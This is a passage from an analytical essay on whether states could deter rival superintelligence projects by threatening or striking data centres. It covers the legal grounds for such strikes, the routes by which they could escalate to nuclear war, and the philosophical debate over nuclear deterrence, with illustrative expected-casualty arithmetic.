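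The companies might be easier to frighten than their governments. During its war with Spain in 1898, the United States cut undersea telegraph cables that belonged to a British company, and in 1923 a tribunal ruled that it owed no compensation. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) argues that claims against states over the Gulf attacks would probably fail for the same reason, and that ordinary commercial insurance often excludes war. A company that might lose a $40 billion site without compensation could decide to postpone a training run even if its government wanted it to proceed. The government could prevent this by promising to cover the loss.

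### Would a treaty change the answer?

A ban on large training runs would remove part of the mismatch. If B had signed it, stopping would only mean keeping its word, so *H* might fall to zero. That would bring the necessary chance of an attack back down to 25 percent. Other governments would also find it easier to support A.

A broken treaty does not by itself give anyone the right to use force, and the UN Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. Scher and colleagues try to solve this problem with consent. The parties to their draft treaty agree in advance that a necessary and proportionate strike on a forbidden project is not an act of aggression, and promise not to retaliate. States have given this kind of consent before. Members of the African Union, for example, have given it the right to intervene in any of them to stop genocide. Still, a government that had been bombed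 might say that it had withdrawn its consent, or that the strike broke the treaty's conditions.

The draft has several protections against abuse. The attacker must explain publicly what it is hitting and when it will stop, and must not use the attack to seize territory or overthrow a government. An executive council then reviews the strike. But the council's first members would be the United States and China, so if one bombed the other, both would have to judge the strike.

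The draft treaty allows strikes on countries that never signed it. Consent cannot justify these strikes, because a treaty does not bind countries outside it. Scher and colleagues support the idea by citing Stuxnet, the 2025 bombing of Iran and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998. These cases show that powerful states are willing to act, but many lawyers consider the two bombing campaigns illegal.

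The Security Council could provide a firmer basis by declaring any attempt to build superintelligence a threat to the peace. All UN members must carry out the Council's decisions, so it could ban such attempts everywhere and authorise force against violators. It did something similar in 2004, when it ordered every state to help keep weapons of mass destruction out of terrorists' hands, though it did not authorise force. The United States and China would presumably support the measure if they had already agreed to the ban, but Russia, Britain and France could each veto it. If one of these five later broke the ban, it could veto any new resolution against itself, so the original resolution would have to authorise force in advance.

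## How could a threat over AI lead to nuclear war?

A government that bombed a rival's data centre would probably hope that the fighting stopped there. But leaders who are under pressure or have wrong information can make deliberate decisions that lead to nuclear war. This could happen even if wars do not start by accident, as Karl Mueller assumes in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He thinks the historical evidence for that assumption is strong.

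### Retaliation for a conventional strike

Suppose state A fires conventional missiles at state B's largest training site and kills some of its staff. B could destroy one of A's data centres in return. But Mueller points out that a state losing the AI race might welcome this exchange, because it would lose less than it destroyed. So if B is ahead, it has a reason to hit something A values more, such as the base that launched the missiles. A must then accept the loss or strike again.

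A could try to keep its attack too small to provoke much of a response, though an attack that small would leave most of B's AI industry intact. Mueller is sure that some attacks would be too limited to risk nuclear retaliation, but neither side can know in advance exactly how large an attack can be before it creates that risk.

Nuclear powers have stopped fighting after exchanging conventional strikes. In May 2025 India bombed what it called terrorist camps in Pakistan, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. Within four days the two countries were attacking each other's air bases, and then they agreed to a ceasefire. But India could stop once it had punished Pakistan, whereas A would have to keep attacking for as long as B kept rebuilding.

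Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that B retaliates, a 50 percent chance that A then strikes again, and a 10 percent chance that the resulting fighting turns nuclear. A single attack then carries a 4 percent risk of nuclear war. If A has to attack three times to keep the project stopped, the risk rises to about 12 percent.

The first nuclear use might be small. James Fearon, writing in the same collection, thinks a nuclear power can respond to coercion by using a few weapons at a time if the stakes are high enough. If B were losing the conventional fight, it might use one nuclear weapon to frighten A into stopping, and A would have to decide how to respond.

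### A strike mistaken for an attack on nuclear forces

B might not know that A was aiming at a data centre. B's commanders would have only minutes to work out where the missiles were going and what they carried, and some missiles, including China's DF-26, can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. A might also attack B's radars and command networks first so that its aircraft could get through, and a country trying to destroy B's nuclear forces would probably start the same way.

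The danger of a mistaken launch depends on how safe B's nuclear weapons are from attack. Suppose that launching them in error would do B 5,000 units of harm, because it would start a nuclear war, and that waiting would do B an extra 1,000 units of harm if A really was attacking its nuclear forces. B should then launch only if it is more than 83 percent sure that the attack is real. But if B believes that A can destroy nearly all its weapons, the extra harm from waiting might be 5,000 units, and B should launch if it is more than 50 percent sure.

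Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. AI could make such a crisis worse. According to *Against racing to AGI*, an AI that could find missiles and submarines, or seemed able to, would push nuclear powers towards hair-trigger alert. AI could also speed up military decisions so much that leaders would have too little time to call each other on a hotline.

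Governments sometimes wait before responding to an apparent attack. In March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, and Pakistan did not fire back. But that was one missile in a quiet period, whereas an attack on a large AI project might involve dozens of missiles during a crisis.

### A false belief that superintelligence is close

Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about the speed of AI progress matter more for stability than the actual speed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give an example in *Against racing to AGI*. One state mistakenly believes that its rival is training its most advanced model in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has started hiding its work. To keep its threat credible, the first state considers firing missiles at the building.

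Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the "pre-AGI zone", when governments are very unsure about their rivals' progress and intentions. In 2025 she assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which now looks too long. She argues that a faster race could be safer if governments could track each other's progress, for example through published test results and developers' use of computing power.

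Arithmetic supports the part of Kreps's argument that favours speed. Suppose A's intelligence agencies review B's AI programme every month, and each review has a 1 percent chance of wrongly concluding that superintelligence is imminent. The chance of at least one false alarm is 84 percent over 15 years but only 21 percent over two years. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who also contributed to the collection, replies that speed is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security. If the rush also made A's intelligence less reliable, so that each review had a 5 percent chance of error, the chance of a false alarm within two years would be 71 percent. Kreps's case therefore depends on openness at least as much as on speed, and she concedes that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it opens up and its rival does not.

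Governments may also misjudge what their rivals want. AGI is not the guiding goal for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, according to CNAS (2026), so Americans could easily believe they are in a race when they are not. Chinese leaders could make the opposite mistake, because influential people in China, Delaney notes, are more sceptical than Americans that current methods will lead to superintelligence. If the sceptics are wrong, Chinese leaders might find out suddenly and have little time to decide what to do.

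False intelligence produced with AI has already brought the United States close to a confrontation with China. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to write an intelligence report, which stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme (Sam Biddle, 2026, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*). The American military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes the episode as a near miss. The headline of The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* calls the intelligence report "entirely false".

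A similar mistake about an AI training run would be harder to correct, because a navy can watch or search a ship, but A's inspectors cannot enter B's data centre to check what the chips are doing.

### What Americans chose in RAND's exercises

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise on how an American government might respond to alarming news about Chinese AI. In the exercise, called Two Moonshots, participants met under a simulated national security adviser and recommended a policy to the president. They first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company said it had passed a performance threshold that amounted to AGI and asked for direct government support.

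Participants often recommended helping American companies go faster by investing capital and relaxing energy regulations. Some suggested giving them access to sensitive or even classified data. But participants disagreed about how hard to push against China. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a major advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Those who worried more about the dangers of AI itself were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

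The same intelligence could therefore lead to talks or to a confrontation, depending on what the president's advisers already believed about AGI. Participants knew they had to judge whether the technical claims were true, and wanted the government to be able to do this quickly. Skipping the usual procedures would make that judgment harder, because they give officials a chance to catch a false report before anyone acts on it.

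A second *Infinite Potential* report (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a different exercise, Robot Insurgency, in which participants stressed that they needed to find out quickly who was responsible for an attack before choosing a response. Neither exercise can show what a real president would do. Rich Girven, who describes the series for RAND, says its goal is preparedness rather than prediction.

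### A leader who feels bound by a public threat

Suppose A has publicly promised to attack if B exceeds 10²⁸ operations, and B does so. Attacking would bring A a benefit of 250 but a harm of 300, including the risk of nuclear war, so A would rather not attack. But if A's leaders would lose 80 in reputation by backing down, the threat they made to avoid a war gives them a reason to start one, because attacking would mean a net loss of only 50.

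As Schelling explained, such commitments also make a threat more believable. Mueller mentions that a state can also do this by putting the assets a rival might attack near civilians, which makes escalation seem more likely. Hendrycks and his co-authors instead advise states to build large data centres far from cities. If B built its data centres near cities, A would be more hesitant to attack, but an attack would kill many more people and put B's government under more pressure to retaliate.

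Leaders often find ways to avoid carrying out their threats. Mueller says that American and Russian leaders have provided many examples in the past decade. In an earlier case, President Obama warned Syria in 2012 against using chemical weapons. When Syria used them the following year, he accepted a deal to remove the weapons rather than bomb the country. A could similarly back down over AI if B offered a pause or an inspection that A's leaders could present as a success.

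### A target that speeds up or hides its project

B might respond to a threat by rushing to build superintelligence before A is ready to attack. Mazarr points out that a state that succeeded could then prevent the attack. A government in such a rush would be tempted to skip safety tests, and *Demonstrating Restraint* raises the possibility that threatened states will develop AI recklessly.

B might also hide its project or protect it better, as Iraq did with its nuclear programme after Israel bombed Osirak. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect valuable AI projects to improve their security, perhaps by using large numbers of AIs to fix software flaws. If cyberattacks and sabotage stopped working, A would lose the milder first steps that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose and could threaten only missile strikes.

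These responses make A more afraid, because A can see less of the project and thinks it has less time. A may then prepare to strike sooner, and B will hurry if it notices the preparations. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned in 2025 that such threats could create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

### Mueller's three ways to avert an attack

Mueller groups ways to prevent attacks on AI projects into three approaches. He has the United States and China in mind, but the approaches would suit any state in B's position.

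| Approach | What B could do | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Protect and pre-empt | Defend, hide, harden or duplicate its AI sites, or attack A's weapons first | Protection is expensive and A can choose the weakest point, while striking first could start a major war |
| Threaten and respond | Promise to retaliate | The promise is hard to believe for small attacks, and A may expect to stay anonymous |
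| Reassure and reward | Share technology, be open about its work or leave its data centres vulnerable | A may distrust B, and shared technology could help A attack |

A government will probably combine all three, but some of the measures conflict. B cannot both protect its data centres as well as possible and leave them exposed to reassure A. If B builds missiles so it can retaliate, A may think B is preparing to attack. Mueller is more confident about measures that threaten nobody, such as spare computing capacity and better ways to identify who carried out a cyberattack.

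He also advises the leader in AI not to exaggerate the military power of AGI, because an insecure rival might believe it. The American government may find this hard to ensure, since AI companies influence such beliefs more than it does and can attract investors by making dramatic claims.

Mueller sees no reason why deterrence should work less well against wars over AI than against other wars, unless leaders come to believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous. He expects major wars to remain the easiest to deter, because everyone can see how much harm they would do. Small or secret attacks look safer to an attacker, so they are harder to deter, and they can grow into large wars.

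### Would clear rules lower the risk?

Defenders of MAIM reply that refusing to make threats would not remove the danger, because they expect rivals to consider attacking anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja say a country with weak AI, such as Russia, might even prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models. They call the present situation "unstructured preemption" and think agreed escalation ladders, regular talks and inspections would make it safer.

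*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study the same rivalry. In its simplest model, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but sabotage is the better choice for each country whatever the other does, so both choose it. This supports the claim that the danger exists without MAIM. But when Root adds pre-emptive strikes to the model, the rivalry becomes less stable. Cooperation becomes more plausible only when he includes dangers that threaten both countries, such as the misuse of AI.

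Agreed rules for escalation could make an attack on a rival's AI project less likely to lead to nuclear war, but they could also make attacks more likely by making them an accepted response. Suppose that without the rules there is a 20 percent chance of an attack, and a 10 percent chance that an attack leads to nuclear war. The overall risk is 2 percent. If the rules halved the chance of escalation and attacks became no more likely, the overall risk would fall to 1 percent. If the chance of an attack rose above 40 percent, the overall risk would be higher than it was without the rules.

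Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that both deterrence and an AGI race would increase the risk of nuclear escalation. They decline to say which would increase it more, and nobody has good evidence for the size of either increase. They think deterrence deserves further study because it could buy time. But deterrence depends on what leaders believe, and a saying in nuclear security is that there is always someone who "doesn't get the word". President Kennedy used a cruder version during the Cuban Missile Crisis, when he learned that an American spy plane had strayed over the Soviet Union.

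### Pledges not to attack

Mazarr's 2026 proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, would replace threats with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. Mazarr knows that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so the United States would also gather better intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing so that it did not fall far behind, and make its data centres and the rest of society harder to disrupt.

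He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The Cold War did not become a direct war because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. He also expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would justify a war.

Frelinger and Mueller propose something similar in their AGI Rideout strategy. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new weapons that a rival might develop with AI, so that it could survive a rival's breakthrough without having to prevent it. The strategy isn't meant to win the AI race or to slow it.

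A pledge is more believable if neither side would gain by breaking it. In the first example, A would lose 500 if B succeeded, and an attack was worth 250 to A, so A would break its promise if attacking meant losing only 200. If B spread out its data centres, cutting the attack's chance of success from 50 to 35 percent, an attack would be worth only 175. A could get the same result by improving its own defences until it would lose 350 instead of 500 if B succeeded. In either case, A would lose more by attacking than it gained, so it would keep its promise out of self-interest.

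But Mazarr's plan could fail if AI suddenly began to improve itself, because A might then face a single moment of danger, which he does not expect. Protecting data centres also takes years, and while B was still moving its chips underground, A could conclude that an attack would be less likely to succeed later. B could reduce this danger by explaining its plans in advance and allowing inspections. A could improve its own defences at the same time, so that it had less to fear when B finished.

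## Can it be right to threaten nuclear retaliation to stop AI development?

A government that would not pledge restraint might defend its nuclear threats on moral grounds by arguing that if a threat works, the rival stops its project and nobody dies. Philosophers and theologians debated the same defence of nuclear deterrence during the Cold War. Most agreed that destroying cities would be wrong, but they disagreed about whether a government could rightly threaten to do it.

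### Kavka's three paradoxes

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nation, N, that can reliably prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. N is confident that the threat will work if N means it, but fears that spies would discover a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people, and the fallout might destroy the human race. N knows that retaliating would then be wrong.

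Kavka calls this a Special Deterrent Situation, which has four conditions. First, to prevent a terrible injustice, the defender probably has to form a real intention to harm innocent people. Second, forming that intention would very likely prevent the injustice. Third, carrying it out would do about as much harm as the injustice, or less. Fourth, if the injustice happened anyway, the defender would have decisive moral reasons not to carry it out. Kavka also assumes that when enormous harm and serious injustice are at stake, people morally should do whatever can be expected to turn out best, so long as it carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil.

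His first paradox concerns the Wrongful Intentions Principle, which holds that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. Most people accept this. A man who loads a gun to shoot his neighbour has done wrong even if the neighbour drops dead first. Intending to shoot the neighbour only if he gives another insult seems nearly as bad. But N's intention to retaliate will probably prevent an attack without any killing, so by Kavka's assumption N ought to form it. It is therefore right for N to intend something that it would be wrong to do. According to Kavka, the paradox arises because the principle makes the morality of an intention depend only on the intended act, whereas a deterrent intention affects other people before anyone acts on it.

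Now suppose that N's leaders are good and rational. Because they are good, they accept that the moral reason against retaliating is decisive, and because they are rational, they cannot intend to do what they see decisive reason not to do. So they cannot form the intention to retaliate, although a vengeful leader easily could. The second paradox is that their goodness prevents them from forming an intention that it would be right to form.

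Third, it follows that good leaders in this position should try to corrupt themselves, perhaps through re-education that would make them want revenge. A leader who is already vengeful should not reform, because N would lose the intention that protects it.

Kavka saw no satisfactory way to resolve the paradoxes. He thought few real cases would meet all his conditions, since a defender can usually bluff. A later dissertation, *Nuclear Deterrence and Wrongful Intentions*, defends the Wrongful Intentions Principle in every situation. This removes the paradoxes, but it means that N may not form the intention to retaliate, even if doing so would prevent its own destruction.

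### Must a rational leader carry out the threat?

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1984 that N should retaliate. According to MacIntosh's *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991), Gauthier reasoned that if forming an intention best serves a person's aims, it is rational to form it and therefore rational to act on it. N would gain nothing by retaliating after its threat failed, but it would be carrying out the plan that had been its best option.

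David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, replied that forming the intention to retaliate and actually retaliating are different acts, and that the first can be right even if the second is wrong. A missile officer who forms the intention protects his country but is also ready to commit a massacre. Lewis called such a man "benefactor and fiend in one" and saw no need for a single verdict on him.

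Lewis also thought American nuclear deterrence was not paradoxical in practice. After an attack, a president would not know how much of the country had survived, or whether a counterattack might save the rest by destroying missiles the enemy had not yet fired. American forces could therefore intend to retaliate only when it might do some good, and Lewis thought this threat was frightening enough.

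State A could not easily use this argument to justify a nuclear threat against state B's cities, because destroying them after B had finished its model would protect nobody. Attacking B's computing sites might do some good, but A would need nuclear weapons only to destroy hundreds of sites at once, and such an attack would kill a great many people.

Gauthier later changed his mind. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) describes two farmers who share a lane. When one plans to stop helping with its upkeep, the other threatens to let it fall apart, even though she would rather maintain it alone than lose it. If the first farmer stops anyway, her threat has failed. Carrying it out would leave her worse off than if she had never made it, so she has no good reason to do so.

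Gauthier allowed that it can be rational to carry out a failed threat if doing so is part of a policy that is beneficial overall, as when a firm always punishes competitors who cut their prices. But an "apocalyptic threat" would bring disaster on the person who carried it out, and he thought no policy could make up for that. He concluded that a rational person could not sincerely make such a threat. A nuclear threat against a rival that can strike back is apocalyptic in this sense. If Gauthier was right, A's leaders could make one sincerely only if they thought that B's AI would otherwise destroy them and that a nuclear attack could still prevent it.

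### Absolute rules and supreme emergencies

Some moralists hold that no amount of good could justify a threat against cities. *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (Finnis, Boyle and Grisez, 1987) concluded that nuclear deterrence was unjustifiable. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, its argument starts from the claim that it is always wrong to kill innocent people intentionally. A threat to destroy cities includes the intention to do so if the enemy attacks. In an earlier lecture, *Radical Thoughts on Nuclear Deterrence*, Grisez compared this to a robber who carries a loaded gun and hopes not to use it, but is already morally a murderer because he is prepared to kill.

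They wanted the West to give up its deterrent even though they expected the Soviet Union to take advantage. By the same reasoning, A could not threaten B's cities even if the threat were certain to save everyone on Earth. This conclusion is very hard to accept, but the argument was meant to hold whatever the consequences.

The political philosopher Michael Walzer allowed an exception to the rule against killing innocent people in what he called a supreme emergency. According to The New York Review of Books, he argued that when a regime like Nazi Germany threatens the existence of a civilisation, its defenders may break the rule, though they remain guilty of doing so. He applied this to Britain's bombing of German cities. Finnis and his co-authors would reply that Walzer is letting consequences decide, which they think they have shown to be a mistake.

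Human extinction would be a greater disaster than a Nazi victory, so an imminent threat of it would surely count as an emergency. But by the summer of 1940 Germany had conquered France, and the danger to Britain was obvious without a forecast. A's leaders would be relying on a prediction that many experts reject. If a prediction is enough, any sufficiently frightened government can claim the exception.

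The American Catholic bishops gave nuclear deterrence "strictly conditioned moral acceptance" in their letter *The Challenge of Peace* (1983). They said it was wrong to intend to kill innocent people. Officials told them that the United States did not target Soviet civilians as such, but this did not reassure them, because American planners had identified 60 military targets within Moscow alone. The bishops accepted deterrence only if it served solely to prevent the use of nuclear weapons, involved no more weapons than that required, and was a step towards disarmament.

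The bishops also refused to encourage any extension of deterrence beyond preventing nuclear use "or other actions which could lead directly to a nuclear exchange". A nuclear threat over AI would be such an extension. A training run does not lead directly to a nuclear exchange, though A's leaders might argue that an AI able to find B's rivals' submarines would lead to one. The bishops repeated their conditions after the Cold War, in a statement that their national conference, the USCCB, has published in excerpts.

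In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan (1985) thought the bishops had not followed their own principle. If intending to kill innocent people is absolutely forbidden, they should have demanded that the United States disarm at once. He agreed that there were strong moral objections to nuclear deterrence but thought they should not be based on intention.

To explain why, he imagined two countries facing the same enemy. Sinceria's leaders firmly intend to retaliate if attacked. Incertia's leaders have deliberately avoided deciding, because they think it would be wrong to form that intention. The enemy senses this, so it is more likely to attack Incertia. Suppose it has a 1 percent chance of attacking Sinceria, which would certainly retaliate, and a 5 percent chance of attacking Incertia, which would retaliate half the time. Incertia then has a 2.5 percent chance of using nuclear weapons, compared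 with 1 percent for Sinceria, even though Incertia's leaders have no wrongful intention.

McMahan proposed that deterrence is wrong because it risks doing something terrible. A government can answer this objection by showing that the risk is small or that the alternative is much worse. Being vague would not make A's threat more justified on this view, because if A only hinted at a nuclear response to B's training run, it would be in Incertia's position.

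### How an AI project differs from a nuclear attack

The table applies Kavka's conditions to the Cold War and to a nuclear threat against B's cities over an AI project.

| Kavka's condition | Deterring a nuclear attack | Deterring an AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Only a sincere threat is likely to prevent a terrible injustice | Plausible, if a bluff would leak | Doubtful, as B is attacking nobody and A has milder options |
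| The threat would very likely work | Plausible, though nobody can prove it | Doubtful, especially if B thinks its own survival is at stake |
| The threatened harm is no greater than the harm it prevents | Roughly true | True if the AI would kill everyone, but nobody knows whether it would |
| It would be wrong to carry out the threat | Yes, as it would come too late to help | Yes, if B has finished the model |

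B does not commit an obvious injustice by training a model. Someone who fears extinction can reply that B would be risking everyone's life without their consent, which is a serious wrong even if B means well. That is a good argument if the risk is real and large, but it applies equally to A if A is training similar models. In their self-defence argument, Hendrycks and Khoja assume a rival that seeks domination, which is different from a company that wants to sell a better product.

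The people A would kill did not choose B's project, and most of them would know little about it. Civilians in the Cold War were in a similar position. Lewis described ordinary Soviet citizens as their government's victims, and said that revenge against them would be "off target". An uncontrolled superintelligence would also endanger B's people, so A would be threatening to kill them partly to protect them from their own government's mistake.

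A could also attack while B was still training the model, whereas N could retaliate only after its enemy had struck. An attack that stopped the model in time would not be useless revenge, and it might not be wrong. Kavka's paradox would then disappear, leaving the older question of whether a government may kill some innocent people to save many more.

### Weighing the lives at risk

Even if extinction is worse than nuclear war, as Yudkowsky argues, A would also have to consider how likely each is, because neither is certain.

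Suppose B's project has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, about 8 billion people. If A does nothing, the expected number of deaths is 400 million. Suppose also that a sincere nuclear threat has a 20 percent chance of failing, and that A would then launch an attack that started a war and killed 1 billion people, too late to stop the AI. The 7 billion survivors would still face the 5 percent risk, so the expected number of deaths if the threat fails is 1.35 billion. Since it fails one time in five, the expected number of deaths with the threat is 270 million, which is 130 million fewer than if A does nothing.

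In general, let *x* be the chance that the AI would kill everyone, *f* the chance that the threat fails, and *D* the number of people who would die if A carried it out. The threat saves lives on average if

(1 − *f*) × *x* × 8 billion > *f* × (1 − *x*) × *D*.

The left side is the number of people the threat saves by working, and the right side is the number who die because it fails. The table gives the smallest *x* that would justify the threat on this basis.

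| Chance that the threat fails | 100 million deaths if A carries it out | 1 billion deaths | 4 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.3% | 3% | 11% |
| 50% | 1.2% | 11% | 33% |
| 80% | 5% | 33% | 67% |

All three inputs matter, but people disagree most about *x*. Yudkowsky puts it close to 100 percent, while some sceptics put it below one in a thousand. If the other numbers in the example stay the same, the threat leads on average to 193 million more deaths when *x* is one in a thousand, and 3.1 billion fewer when *x* is 50 percent. Two people could therefore agree about the ethics of nuclear war and still reach opposite conclusions about A's threat.

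The calculation also assumes that the danger ends if B stops. If A or anyone else carries on, B's compliance might lower the risk only from 5 to 4 percent. The expected number of deaths is then 526 million with the threat and 400 million without it. So a government that wants to justify a nuclear threat by the danger of extinction has to stop its own dangerous projects too, as Yudkowsky's moratorium would require.

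A might instead fear that B would use the AI to dominate it. McMahan (1986) discusses a similar trade, in which someone who would rather be "red than dead" accepts a higher chance of Soviet domination for a lower chance of nuclear war. Suppose A has 300 million people and domination is a tenth as bad as death, so that dominating A is as bad as killing 30 million people. Even if B had a 40 percent chance of dominating A, the threat would prevent an expected loss equivalent to only 9.6 million lives, against 200 million deaths from the war it might cause. If B would dominate the whole world, the threat would prevent a loss equivalent to 256 million lives, slightly more than the 200 million deaths. That result depends on a very rough comparison between freedom and life, which is one reason Grisez thought such comparisons impossible.

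Some philosophers would also count the people who would never be born if humanity died out. If they would outnumber people alive today by a thousand to one, the 3 percent threshold in the table falls to about 1 in 32,000, and almost any fear of AI could justify the threat. But nuclear war might also cause extinction, and if it had a 1 percent chance of doing so, the threshold would rise to about 1 in 400. Counting future people therefore strengthens the case against both starting a nuclear war and building the AI.

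Finally, the calculation counts a death that A causes the same as a death that A fails to prevent, which most people do not. If killing someone is ten times as bad as failing to save them, the 3 percent threshold rises to about 30 percent. Finnis and his co-authors would reject any such ratio, but people who accept McMahan's milder principle have to choose one, at least roughly.

### Would it be better to bluff?

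A could avoid these deaths by bluffing, that is, by making the threat without intending to carry it out. Suppose a bluff fails half the time, rather than one time in five, because B is more likely to see through it. With the other numbers unchanged, the expected number of deaths is 200 million, compared with 270 million for a sincere threat. The bluff is better despite failing more often because its failure doesn't lead to nuclear war. Once *x* is above about 8 percent, the sincere threat is better, because its greater chance of stopping the AI outweighs the risk of war.

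However, a leader cannot carry out this kind of bluff alone. Finnis and his co-authors object, as The New York Review of Books explains, that submarine crews have to be ready to fire when ordered, whatever the president has privately decided. McMahan adds that a democratic government cannot tell voters it is bluffing, so they have to authorise what they believe is a real threat.

McMahan does not think this settles the matter. He imagines a leader who alone can release the weapons, knows that he never will, and can prevent a nuclear attack by pretending that he would. His officers would have the wrongful intention, but there would be no risk that anyone would act on it. McMahan thinks this leader would have a duty to bluff.

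Real leaders cannot be so sure that they or their successors would not carry out the threat. Russell accepted that his proposed threat against the Soviet Union could not be a bluff. A bluff over AI might also have to last for years, and a new president might intend to follow through on it.

### Conventional force and the risk of nuclear war

A threat to destroy only B's data centres avoids many of these objections. Even Grisez accepts some threats. If a father may shoot a man trying to kidnap his child, he may also threaten to shoot anyone who tries. Likewise, a government may threaten to do anything it would be allowed to do.

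The engineers in a data centre are innocent in Grisez's sense, because they are not taking part in violence. But A does not need them to die, since it could warn them to leave and the attack would work just as well on an empty building. By contrast, a threat against B's cities deters because people would die there. A would still need a good enough reason to attack the data centre, and should attack only after less harmful means have failed.

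Most of the expected deaths from a conventional attack would come from the nuclear war it might start. If the attack killed 1,000 people and had a 10 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that killed 1 billion, the expected number of deaths would be about 100 million. In the table above, a threat to carry out such an attack that fails half the time is worth making if *x* is above 1.2 percent. A nuclear threat that fails one time in five is worth making only if *x* is at least 3 percent. So conventional threats can be easier to justify even if they fail much more often.

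Yudkowsky's proposal to bomb forbidden data centres depends on a distinction between threatening nuclear war and risking it. Kavka similarly distinguishes a driver who speeds to hospital with a sick passenger, deliberately risking killing someone by accident, from a mild young man who joins a violent gang and risks becoming someone who kills on purpose. A government that bombs a data centre is more like the driver, while one that threatens to destroy cities is more like the gang member.

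The comparison with the driver is imperfect because B's leaders would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and they would share the blame if they did. But A would have given them a reason to, and the deaths would be just as bad whoever caused them. If B did strike, A would have to decide whether to retaliate, so a government that bombs a data centre still risks committing a massacre itself unless it has firmly decided not to respond with nuclear weapons.

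Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, such as a risky blockade, lies between a plain nuclear threat and a conventional attack. It differs morally from a conventional attack because A would want the danger to exist. The driver would be happy for the roads to be empty, and a government bombing a data centre would be happy if B could not retaliate. But a government using Schelling's method would lose its leverage if the risk of nuclear war disappeared, so it cannot excuse that risk as an unwanted side effect.
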